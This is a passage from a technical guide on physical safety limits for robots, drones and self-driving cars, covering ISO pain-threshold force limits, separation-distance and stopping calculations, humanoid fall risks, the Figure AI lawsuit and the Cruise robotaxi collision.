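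Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the estimates with measurements. Their study, led by the Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg, tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pressed a contact piece in at 1 mm/s until the person released it. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot repeatedly, 0.05 m/s faster each time (0.01 m/s on the head), until the person reported pain. The pendulum weighed 16.5 kg in the first tests and 6.5 kg in the second, roughly the range of effective mass in collaborative arms. The contact pieces included the 14 mm metal block from Mainz and a blunt foam disc 30 mm across. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense up before the impact.

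A Korean team led by Kyung Hee University also used a pendulum in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024). The team struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a rounded wedge and a wider cylinder, starting at 0.8 m/s and increasing the speed in steps of 0.1 m/s to at most 2 m/s. An earlier Korean study had repeated the Mainz squeezing tests with 90 men at 15 places on the body.

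These studies support ISO's decision to use pain as the criterion. Behrens and colleagues tested the arms and legs first, and moved on to more delicate areas only after confirming that the forces that caused pain were significantly lower than those that could injure. In 148 trials, Han and colleagues saw no bruises and only two cases of reddened skin, both where the wedge hit a thigh. A robot that touches a healthy adult's arm or thigh with a blunt surface, at a force no higher than the pain threshold, is therefore unlikely to do lasting damage.

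These studies give less support to a single limit for each body region. In the Fraunhofer study, men and women had different thresholds in some regions, so one limit protects some people less than others. Behrens and colleagues built a statistical model that calculates a limit for any chosen share of a mixed workforce. In the Korean pendulum study, the wedge typically caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder. Han and colleagues doubt that one value per body region can cover robots of many shapes.

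ISO sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, and Han and colleagues used the same percentile for their candidate limit. At that level, three in four of the people tested had already begun to feel pain. A company that wants most of its workers to feel no pain would need a lower percentile, which the Fraunhofer model lets it choose.

The stiffness and mass values are also questionable. For an upper arm, ISO's stiffness of 30 N/mm and mass of 3 kg imply that the force peaks within 16 ms, however heavy the object that hits the arm. Han and colleagues measured average times of 28.5 and 34.9 ms with their two impactors. Either the men's flesh was softer than ISO assumes, which would allow a higher speed limit, or more of the body moved with the arm, which would require a lower one.

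The speed limit for the neck is the least reassuring in the table. The formula allows 1.27 m/s, but the physicians on the Fraunhofer study refused to allow tests on the neck muscle because a blow to the nearby nerves could have unpredictable consequences. Designers should therefore keep the arm away from people's necks.

The older limits are still in force. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO left them unchanged in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, three years after the Fraunhofer results came out.

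### Half the moving mass is a rough guess

ISO's estimate of the robot's effective mass doesn't account for the arm's pose or the direction of the blow. If the packing arm were a uniform 27 kg beam turning on one joint at its base, someone pushing the far end sideways would feel a third of the beam's mass, 9 kg, plus the 2 kg item in the gripper, for a total of 11 kg. A push along the beam's length would press against the joint's bearing, and the beam wouldn't move. ISO's 15.5 kg is therefore too high for a sideways blow and far too low for a lengthwise one. This is an extreme case, since real arms have more joints, but a nearly straight arm comes close to it.

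The more exact formula for the effective mass in a direction u is

m_u = [uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u]⁻¹

The matrix M describes the inertia of the joints in the current pose, and the matrix J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The expression in brackets measures how readily the contact point accelerates when pushed along u, and its reciprocal is the mass a person would feel. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which ISO's estimate was often too cautious, which reduced productivity, but in some poses missed effects that could hurt someone.

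Anyone can calculate the rough estimate from a data sheet, and it doesn't change as the arm moves. The exact formula needs an accurate model of the arm's inertia, and unknown payloads, friction and flexing all make the model less accurate. If a safety function used the exact formula to set speed limits from moment to moment, the function's rating would have to cover the model too. A designer can instead use the formula offline to find the worst pose on the planned path, then set one fixed speed cap based on that pose. A learned policy has no planned path, so the designer has to search every pose the reach limit allows.

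The estimate of the robot's effective mass hardly matters if the person's hand is free to move, because the hand is so much lighter than the robot arm. The permissible speed is 1.40 m/s for a 5 kg robot and 1.32 m/s for an infinitely heavy one. The estimate matters more if the hand is pinned, because the permissible speed is then inversely proportional to the square root of the robot's effective mass. A robot with four times the effective mass has to move at half the speed.

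An arm with a spare joint can often reach the same point with its elbow in different positions. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers that choose the position with the least effective mass in the likely direction of a collision.

### Slow robots and sharp tools

A speed of 250 mm/s, which appears often in robot safety, is safe for contact with a pinned hand only if the robot is light enough. With k = 75 N/mm and a force limit of 280 N, the heaviest effective mass that can hit a pinned hand at that speed is 16.7 kg. An industrial arm with an effective mass of 100 kg would produce a peak force of about 685 N, and would have to slow to 100 mm/s to stay within the limit.

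The speed cap for manual operation is not based on a pain threshold, so it is a mistake to use it for contact with people without checking the mass involved.

A manufacturer's presets can mislead in the same way. On the UR10e that Svarny and colleagues tested, the second most restrictive of four presets allows a tool speed of 0.75 m/s and a tool force of 120 N. The formula predicts that a collision at only 0.5 m/s would put about 530 N on a pinned hand. The preset is a reasonable general setting, but it does not make an application safe for contact.

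Sharp tools, such as the box-opening knife, are a more serious problem because they can injure at forces well within the limits. On the back of a hand, a force at the sustained limit of 140 N produces a pressure above the limit of 190 N/cm² if the contact area is less than about 0.74 cm².

ISO sets pressure limits as well as force limits, and it rules out sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface. Behrens and colleagues cite work that counts an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. But a gripper, a tool or a broken item can add a sharp edge after the robot has been measured, and pressure is much harder to measure than force. Han and colleagues put a pressure-sensing film on their impactors and had to discard the data, because the film didn't cover the surface evenly and probably responded too slowly to catch the peak.

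Zanella and colleagues suggest that designers who know the real contact area should adjust the force limit to match, so that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permissible speed. This works only while the pressure limit is tighter than the force limit, because a contact has to satisfy both, and a bigger pad doesn't raise the force that ISO allows on a hand.

### The first peak comes before the robot can react

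Many collaborative arms detect collisions, either from the currents or torques in their joints or from a touch-sensitive skin, but they react too slowly for this to justify a higher speed. In the spring model the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds, which for the packing arm is about 4 ms on a free hand and 23 ms on a pinned one. The packing arm's control system takes 100 ms to react, so the force peaks before the brakes begin to work. Even for the softer flesh in the Korean pendulum study, the average times to peak force were only 28.5 to 40.6 ms. A faster detector might help with a pinned hand, but the arm would still have to sense the contact and lose most of its speed in about 20 ms.

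The first force peak depends on speed, effective mass and padding, which are all set before contact. Detecting contact is still valuable because it determines whether the arm keeps pressing and for how long, which is what the sustained limit covers.

Svarny and colleagues tested how much padding reduces collision forces. They measured 2,250 collisions with two collaborative arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, and a much heavier industrial arm, with and without AIRSKIN, a soft cover that also senses contact. When the struck object could recoil, the softness of the cover alone lowered the peak force by about 40%. When it could not recoil, they could not separate the cover's effect from that of the collaborative arms' own collision detection and reaction.

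They also extended ISO's formula to include the padding. A pad with stiffness k_s that can compress by a distance d_s absorbs up to ½k_s d_s², so the energy balance becomes

½μv² = F²/2k + ½k_s d_s²

The pad compresses by 16 mm and has a stiffness of 3,000 N/m, so it can absorb up to 0.38 J, nearly three quarters of the 0.52 J that the hand can take. It raises the permissible speed against a pinned hand from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s for the UR10e and from 0.32 to 0.43 m/s for the iiwa.

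ISO's formula is sometimes very cautious. In some configurations, the arms could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and still stay within the impact limit. But the stopping behavior, the direction of impact and the robot's own reaction all changed the result, so a factor of four isn't a safe assumption for an arm that hasn't been measured. Svarny and colleagues conclude that on-site measurement is essential.

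### Measuring contact force on site

The integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job, makes these measurements before people start work beside the robot. The instrument is a block with a load cell, a spring and a rubber-like pad that takes the place of the body part. Svarny and colleagues used a commercial device that measures 20 to 500 N with an error of up to 3 N and takes 1,000 readings a second. They fitted it with a 75 N/mm spring and a pad of a specified hardness to represent the back of a hand. A thigh or a chest needs a different spring and pad.

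For the packing arm, the integrator would start with the list of places where the arm could hit or trap someone, such as the carton wall, the bench edge and the end of the conveyor. At each place the integrator:

- fixes the device rigidly where a hand could be trapped, with the spring and pad for a hand;
- loads the gripper with the heaviest item and sets the arm to the fastest speed that its limits allow there;
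- runs the arm into the device several times and records the force for a few seconds each time;
- compares the highest force in the first half second with 280 N, and the force after that with 140 N.

Starting at low speed and working up is wise, since a hard collision can exceed the device's measuring range. The integrator should also test in the poses where the arm's effective mass is highest, and repeat the test with pressure film if the gripper has any narrow edges.

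With a learned policy, the integrator should run the test at the enforced limits, however gently the policy normally moves.

Free impacts are harder to reproduce. Svarny and colleagues mounted their device on a carriage with drawer slides so that it could recoil, but the moving part weighed 5.3 kg, nearly nine times the effective mass of a hand. According to the formula, a 15 kg robot would reach 280 N against that carriage at about 0.52 m/s, compared with 1.35 m/s against a free hand. Passing a test on such a rig is therefore good evidence that the force on a free hand would stay within the limit, but failing doesn't prove that a real hand would experience the same force.

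In an illustrative failed test, the arm comes down on the device at the carton wall at 250 mm/s. The formula predicted 270 N, but the force climbs to 310 N within about 25 ms, then falls and stays at 155 N until someone frees the device. The contact exceeds both limits. The first peak fits an effective mass of 20.5 kg in that pose, not the 15.5 kg given by the rule of thumb. The steady 155 N means that the arm detected the collision and stopped, but locked its brakes with the gripper still pressing down.

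The two failures need different remedies. Peak force is proportional to speed, so slowing to 220 mm/s should bring the first peak down to about 273 N. Padding or a lighter gripper would also help. To reduce the sustained force, the arm needs to back away or go slack after a collision. Better still, the integrator could move the carton so that there is no wall to pin a hand against. The integrator has to repeat the test after any of these changes.

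Svarny and colleagues also recorded a less obvious failure, in which the force swings up and down after the first peak. The average may look acceptable even when the swings exceed the limit, so the integrator has to check the whole force curve.

### The force tests in the Figure AI lawsuit

A dispute over tests of this kind has reached a US court. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company on November 21, 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The complaint alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives about the robots.

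Some of those warnings concerned impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. According to the complaint, as quoted in Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and its impacts measured "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator's steel door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

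Gruendel also alleges that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because of how it looked, and cut back a safety plan that the company had shown to investors. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a 2025 blog post on the complaint, adds that Figure allegedly dropped a certification for the emergency stop and let employees stand near the robots without the required barriers or training.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would "thoroughly discredit" the claims in court. According to the complaint, Figure dismissed Gruendel on September 2, 2025, a few weeks after a raise and a positive review, and gave a "change in business direction" as the official reason at the time.

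The published accounts of the tests leave out most of what an engineer would need to judge them. Twenty times the threshold of pain would be 1,300 N if the threshold was ISO's sustained limit for the face, and 5,600 N if it was the impact limit for a hand. The accounts don't specify the body region, the spring and pad on the instrument, whether the target could recoil, or whether the robot's controls would have allowed it to run at the tested speed near people. If the controls would have allowed that speed, even 1,300 N would rule out contact with a person at that speed. If the test bypassed the limits, it measured what the motors can do, which is a good reason to have limits but isn't evidence that they failed.

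As of early December 2026, no court had tested any of the claims at trial, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure has replaced the Figure 02 with the Figure 03, which it plans to put in homes. Even with perfect measurements, ISO's thresholds would be unreliable there, because they are based on data from healthy adult volunteers and a home may contain a toddler or a frail grandparent.

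## Fences, separation distances and stops

A heavy industrial arm, or any arm that carries a blade, often can't meet the contact limits at a useful speed. The designer then has to make sure that nobody is within its reach while it moves.

### Ways to bound a workspace

A fence is the simplest barrier because it works without detecting anyone. It also catches many of the things a machine might throw, such as a carton that slips out of a fast-moving gripper. The gate is its weak point. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot, but a second person could close it and restart the robot while the first is still inside. The reset button belongs outside, where whoever presses it can see the whole cell. A fence suits heavy, fast arms and jobs where people go in only for repairs, but not the packing bench, where a person folds cartons next to the arm all day.

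Mechanical stops limit the robot's movement without restricting people's. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* lists them first among the ways to restrict a robot's axes so that a fault does no damage. Each stop blocks one joint, so a pair on the base joint confines the arm to a wedge-shaped region. This can keep the arm off a walkway, but the stops can't shape the region to fit closely around a conveyor and a carton.

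Safety-rated planes, which are flat boundaries stored in the safety controller, can fit more closely. The controller calculates the positions of the tool and elbow from the joint sensors and stops the arm at a boundary. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 formally defines the term "software limit". Planes suit a cell that does several jobs, because each job can have its own set. But a plane restricts only the robot, so the arm keeps moving if a person leans across it.

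The cell needs a sensor to respond to the person. A light curtain is a row of light beams between two posts, and anything that breaks a beam triggers a stop. It suits an opening that people or goods pass through often. A laser scanner suits open floor that people can approach from several sides. It sweeps a beam in a flat plane, often at shin height, and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, so the designer can draw detection zones of almost any shape. Neither device can block a person or a flung carton, so both rely on the machine stopping in time.

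Many cells combine these methods. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell of 3 m by 1.5 m where a conveyor encloses most of the perimeter and a light curtain covers the open side.

The best choice also depends on how much of the job people do. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three layouts for fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage, where some fasteners are much harder to reach than others. A fence would keep people away from the whole section while the robot worked on the easy fasteners. Fixed sensors would let people work outside a marked area, and a safety zone that travels with the robot would let them work anywhere except right around it. The moving zone wastes the least space but relies the most on sensors, because the area they must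 monitor keeps changing.

### Where to put a light curtain

A light curtain protects a hand only if the machine slows or stops before the hand gets there. ISO 13855, the standard on positioning such devices, gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. In Ding and colleagues' notation it is

S = KT + C

K is the speed of approach, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the time from the broken beam to the end of the dangerous motion. C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before it is detected. It equals 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the width in millimeters of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. C is zero for a curtain that detects a 14 mm finger and 128 mm for one that detects only objects of 30 mm or more.

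In the packing arm's table of limits, a light curtain stands at the bench's midline, and the arm slows from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s when a hand breaks a beam. The control system takes 0.1 s to react and braking takes (1 − 0.25)/5 = 0.15 s, so T is 0.25 s. A hand can travel 50 cm in that time. The arm turns back 23 cm short of the midline, so the curtain is at least 27 cm too close, and a quick reach could meet an arm that is still moving too fast for safe contact.

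The designer could move the curtain toward the person, but the person would then break the beams more often and slow the line. It makes sense to lower the arm's top speed first, from 1 m/s to 0.75 m/s. A cycle then takes about 3.6 s, which is still quick enough for an item every 4 s, and the required distance drops to 40 cm. The designer still has to add the other 17 cm by moving the curtain or making the arm turn back sooner.

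### The separation distance

A light curtain detects only that something has crossed a line, so it has to be placed as if the robot were always at the nearest point of its range. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) uses the actual distance between robot and person to slow or stop the robot, so that it is at rest before the person can reach it.

The distance it has to keep is the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines this as the minimum distance at which the robot can still stop before a collision, and the system updates it whenever the robot or the person moves. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

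S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table shows the separation distance calculation for a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react in both cases. In the first, it moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.3 s to brake to a stop. In the second, it moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 0.15 s.

| Term | Meaning | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
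| S_r | Robot's travel during its reaction time | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| S_s | Robot's braking distance, at a steady deceleration | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.04 m |
| C | Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.19 m | 0.79 m |

More than half of the 1.19 m is distance the person walks. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it then stops sooner, which gives the person less time to walk. Any delay adds to the distance for the same reason. If a slow camera adds 0.1 s to the reaction time, the person covers another 16 cm and the robot another 10 cm.

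The formula is reliable only if its assumptions about people are correct. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m while the robot reacted and braked, so the robot would need a separation of 1.75 m, not 1.19 m. The intrusion allowance also depends on the sensor. A scanner at shin height detects legs, but an outstretched hand may be more than half a meter ahead of them, so an allowance of 20 cm would be far too small.

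A controller usually needs the calculation in reverse, to find the highest speed it can allow at the distance it has just measured. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard solution. With d as the measured distance, v_h as the person's speed, T as the reaction time, a as the robot's deceleration, and C now covering the measurement errors too, it is

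v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

Their experiments used a person's speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m. With those values, the robot can move at 1 m/s when the person is 1.48 m away, at 0.56 m/s at 1 m and at 0.25 m/s at 0.7 m, and it must stop at 0.49 m. The person's hands at the packing bench are often closer than that, so SSM alone would keep the arm stopped for much of the shift. The packing arm's limits combine the two approaches. Detection slows the arm, and contact limits make the slower speed acceptable.

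A simpler rule is often good enough. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a warning field around it. The robot runs at its normal speed while the warning field is clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. Between the two boundaries, its speed increases linearly with distance. For the robot in the last example, the boundaries could be at 0.49 m and 1.48 m. The exact formula gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, so a straight line between those points stays below it. At 1 m, the straight-line rule allows 0.52 m/s, slightly less than the 0.56 m/s the exact formula allows.

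The paper also proposes tracking people in the cell with cameras to learn where they spend their time, and redrawing the fields to match. These records can help a designer move the robot's work away from a busy spot, but they can't justify a shorter separation distance, because the distance has to protect someone who does something unusual.

Parma and colleagues note that the usual calculation assumes the person keeps walking at a constant speed, which causes unnecessary stops. In their trials, plain speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slowed the robot severely. A controller that measured the person's motion well could let the robot move faster when the person is standing still or walking away. Manufacturers have begun to sell certified sensors that track people in real time, following a technical specification from 2022.

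### What a stop does to the power

The separation distance is sufficient only if the robot stops on command. The electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A safety-rated monitored stop adds a safety function to the last category.

| Stop | What happens | What it guards against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Power goes off at once and brakes stop the machine | Faults in the software and motor controls, which play no part in the stop | The machine may leave its path or drop its load |
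| Category 1 | Motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Dropped loads and wild swings during braking, and an unexpected start afterward | A control fault can spoil the braking |
| Category 2 | Motors slow the machine under control and power stays on | Sagging, lost position and a slow restart | A control fault can start the machine again |
| Safety-rated monitored stop | Power stays on, but a safety function cuts it if the robot moves | An unexpected start during a category 2 stop | The robot moves a little before the power goes off |

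A category 0 stop can be very reliable because it needs few parts. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop design in which two monitored contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power. The contactors have a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The chain from the button to the contactors has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years, which is better than PL e requires.

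A monitored stop is much more convenient, since the arm can resume as soon as the person leaves, but it allows some movement after a fault. Suppose a fault accelerates the packing arm from standstill at 5 m/s². In the 0.1 s before the control system reacts, the arm moves 2.5 cm and reaches 0.5 m/s, then travels another 2.5 cm while braking. Those five centimeters may not matter to someone lifting a finished carton away, but the contact formula predicts about 540 N on a hand pinned at 0.5 m/s, nearly twice the impact limit. The mechanic therefore needs a category 1 stop when clearing a jam, with brakes that hold the arm up once the power is off.

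An emergency-stop button is a backup, because it helps only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. Ding and colleagues note that the standards treat it as a supplement to the light curtain and the cell layout, which are supposed to provide most of the protection. The standards also rule out automatic restarts. In the Siemens cell, an operator has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency stop and then confirm on a control panel before the robot can move again.

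### Humanoids fall without power

A category 0 stop makes sense only if the machine is harmless without power. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The robot's safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires power, sensors and working software when one of them may have failed.

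In Ding and colleagues' cell, a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, carried small cubes between two stations. When something broke the light curtain, certified industrial equipment needed at most about 0.1 s to detect it and send a stop command by radio. The robot then took between 0.3 and 1.0 s to come to a stable stand. In the worst case of about 1.1 s, a walking person covers 1.76 m, which adds that much to the separation distance. This is more than the shorter side of the cell, even before any allowance for intrusion or for the robot walking toward the person. If the radio link used its full timeout of 192 ms, the total would be nearly 1.3 s and the person would cover about 2 m.

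A walking robot's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. It can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. The designer has to plan for the slower case. Braking harder doesn't solve the problem, because stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall over.

Ding and colleagues also cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 s every time. These 12 successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 12 trials.

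Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for the robot's balance controller, which also runs on a computer without a safety rating. The stop function as a whole therefore has no performance level, although everything up to the radio command can have one. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced halt to a category 1 stop. It seems closer to category 2, because the robot needs power for as long as it stands.

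A controlled crouch would be a better way for a humanoid to stop, because once it rested on its shins or a support, it could switch off without falling. Even a partial crouch reduces the energy of a fall. If a 60 kg robot's center of mass drops from 0.9 m to 0.5 m, the energy available falls from about 530 J to 290 J. But a crouch takes time and working leg motors, so it doesn't help if the power fails suddenly or the robot is already toppling. It may also be impossible mid-step or while the robot is carrying a heavy box.

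The remaining protection is to keep people out of the area where the robot could land. A humanoid 1.7 m tall that topples like a pole can land anywhere within 1.7 m of its feet, and its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. Outstretched arms, a carried box or a few stumbling steps extend that distance. If somebody could walk in during the second or so that a fall takes, the keep-out radius must be another 1.6 m larger. A keep-out circle more than 6 m across would work in a fenced cell but rule out most jobs beside people.

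*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists fault-tolerant control systems as a current way to make falls less likely. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still reach a balanced stop and triggers one before it becomes impossible. Its prediction is a probability, so it can reduce the risk but can't supply the missing failure rate. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their fenced cells within 18 months, before the standards are ready, so the problem may soon matter outside test cells.

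### Drones need somewhere to land

A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 30 m hits the ground about 2.5 s later at 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying forward at 10 m/s, it lands about 25 m ahead of where the motors stopped. A 1 kg drone gains about 290 J from the fall alone, more than 500 times the 0.52 J that a hand absorbs at the contact limit.

A drone can stop in the air by hovering, but only until its battery runs down. The usual final fallback is therefore to land, which requires thrust, a working height estimate and clear ground below. A drone over a crowd or a busy road may have nowhere safe to land immediately. Flying back to its starting point avoids that problem but requires more battery power and a reliable position estimate. A parachute can help after a motor failure, but it needs enough height to open, and the wind determines where the drone comes down.

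Before the flight, the designer has to plan for the battery charge and landing places that a fallback needs. Descending from 100 m at 3 m/s takes 33 s, so the drone has to start down while it still has enough charge for the descent, plus a margin. The route also has to keep suitable landing places within range, which limits where the drone can go even when everything is working.

### Cars and the minimal risk condition

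A car can stop without falling, but it may then be in the path of a truck, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Developers of self-driving cars therefore program fallback maneuvers that end in a "minimal risk condition", such as standing at the side of the road with the hazard lights on. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates the requirement. The definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible.

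Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had a five-level scale of fallbacks for malfunctions. At level 1 the car finished its shift, and at level 2 it drove back to the depot. At level 3 it pulled over, and at level 4 it slowed gradually to a stop away from places such as intersections. It stopped quickly in its lane only at level 5, when its main driving system had failed completely. The scale ranks how well the car can still drive, so it doesn't cover cases where a fully working car would endanger people nearby by moving.

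### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the Cruise car's data and measured times from that car's first contact with her.

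| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have prevented contact |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
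| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a malfunction stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, about 6 m from its first stop |

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The car dragged her mainly because its collision system wrongly identified where it had hit her. Just before impact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, and the system recorded an impact on the side of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the system's response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.

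The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position and the car drove on, reaching 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, not because it had recognized a person. Koopman, citing Quinn Emanuel, says the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 m.

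Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman puts more weight on the moments before the collision. The car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan but didn't account for a possible collision between them, and it kept accelerating while she was crossing its own lane.

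Koopman's main criticism of the fallback is that the car didn't wait for help. Remote staff connected within 5 s of the impact, but the car had started to move again 0.05 s after stopping, so the pull-over was already under way. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the car this way because the public had criticized earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking traffic. Clearing the lane quickly avoids those complaints, but it means the car moves before anyone has checked what it hit.

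Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators on October 3. Staff played or tried to play a full video at the meetings, but connection problems interfered with several showings, and in most meetings nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company later recalled 950 vehicles.

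The Cruise car differed most from a factory machine in how it restarted. After a protective stop, the humanoid in the Siemens cell can't move until a person confirms that it may. The car moved again without a person's confirmation, based on the same faulty information about the impact that had led it to choose the wrong maneuver.

A limit on driving force might have provided a check that didn't depend on that information. As a rough illustration, a 1,600 kg car needs about 160 N to overcome rolling resistance on level ground, and dragging a 70 kg person might take another 400 N. With its driving force capped at 300 N after a collision, the car could creep forward on a clear road but would stall with a person underneath. On a 5% uphill slope, though, it would need almost 800 N more to overcome gravity, so the cap would have to rise with the slope. If the measured slope were too high by a few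 percentage points, the cap would be high enough for the car to drag the person without stalling.

A more dependable rule is to keep the car still after any collision until someone has established where everyone is, including under the car. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote staff even if the car blocks traffic. To judge well whether the car can move safely, the staff would need a view beneath it and a radio connection that survived the crash. The designer would also have to list the few places where waiting is more dangerous than moving, such as a railway crossing, and decide how far and how fast the car may go to get clear.

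## Geofences and speed caps for drones and vehicles

A fence or a light curtain can surround a robot arm, but drones and cars cover too much ground for that. Their designers instead use a geofence, a boundary on a map that software must keep the machine from crossing. A geofence is only as reliable as the map, the machine's estimate of its own position and the software that compares the two.

### How a drone geofence works

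A drone calculates its position from satellite signals, usually to within a few meters under an open sky. Its software compares that position with a stored map of zones. Fortune (2015) describes the version used by DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker. The app warned the user near a restricted area, and the drone would not enter it.

A geofence can be a keep-out zone, which the drone must not enter, such as an airport, or a keep-in zone, which it must not leave, such as the field it is surveying. Robotaxi companies also use keep-in zones, and their cars accept only trips inside a mapped area. The principle of fail-safe defaults, which is to list what is allowed, favors keep-in zones because a map of forbidden places will always lack some, such as a wildfire that started an hour ago. But consumer drones mostly have keep-out zones, because the manufacturer can't know where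 each owner will want to fly.

Zones can have a floor and a ceiling as well as sides. Many drones use a pressure sensor to measure height from the take-off point. A drone with a 120 m ceiling that takes off from a hilltop 100 m above a valley can therefore fly 220 m above the valley floor.

At the edge of a zone, the software can warn the pilot, hold the drone in a hover, land it or fly it back to its starting point. A warning lets pilots with a good reason continue, but it doesn't stop the others. A drone flying back may cross another zone on the way. The designer also has to plan for a zone that appears around a drone in flight, such as when an authority closes the airspace over a new fire. Hovering would then keep the drone in the way of firefighting aircraft, so it should leave or land.

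### Sizing the buffer

The drone has to start braking before it reaches the boundary. If it flies at speed v, reacts after a delay t, slows at a rate a and may be wrong about its position by a distance e, the buffer it needs is

b = vt + v²/2a + e

Suppose the delay is 0.5 s, the drone brakes at 5 m/s² and the position error is 5 m. At 15 m/s, the drone covers 7.5 m before it starts to brake and 22.5 m while braking, so the buffer is 35 m with the position error included. At 5 m/s, the buffer is 10 m. The last column gives the kinetic energy of a 1 kg drone.

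| Speed | Travel during delay | Braking distance | Position error | Buffer | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | 10 m | 12.5 J |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 5 m | 20 m | 50 J |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 5 m | 35 m | 113 J |
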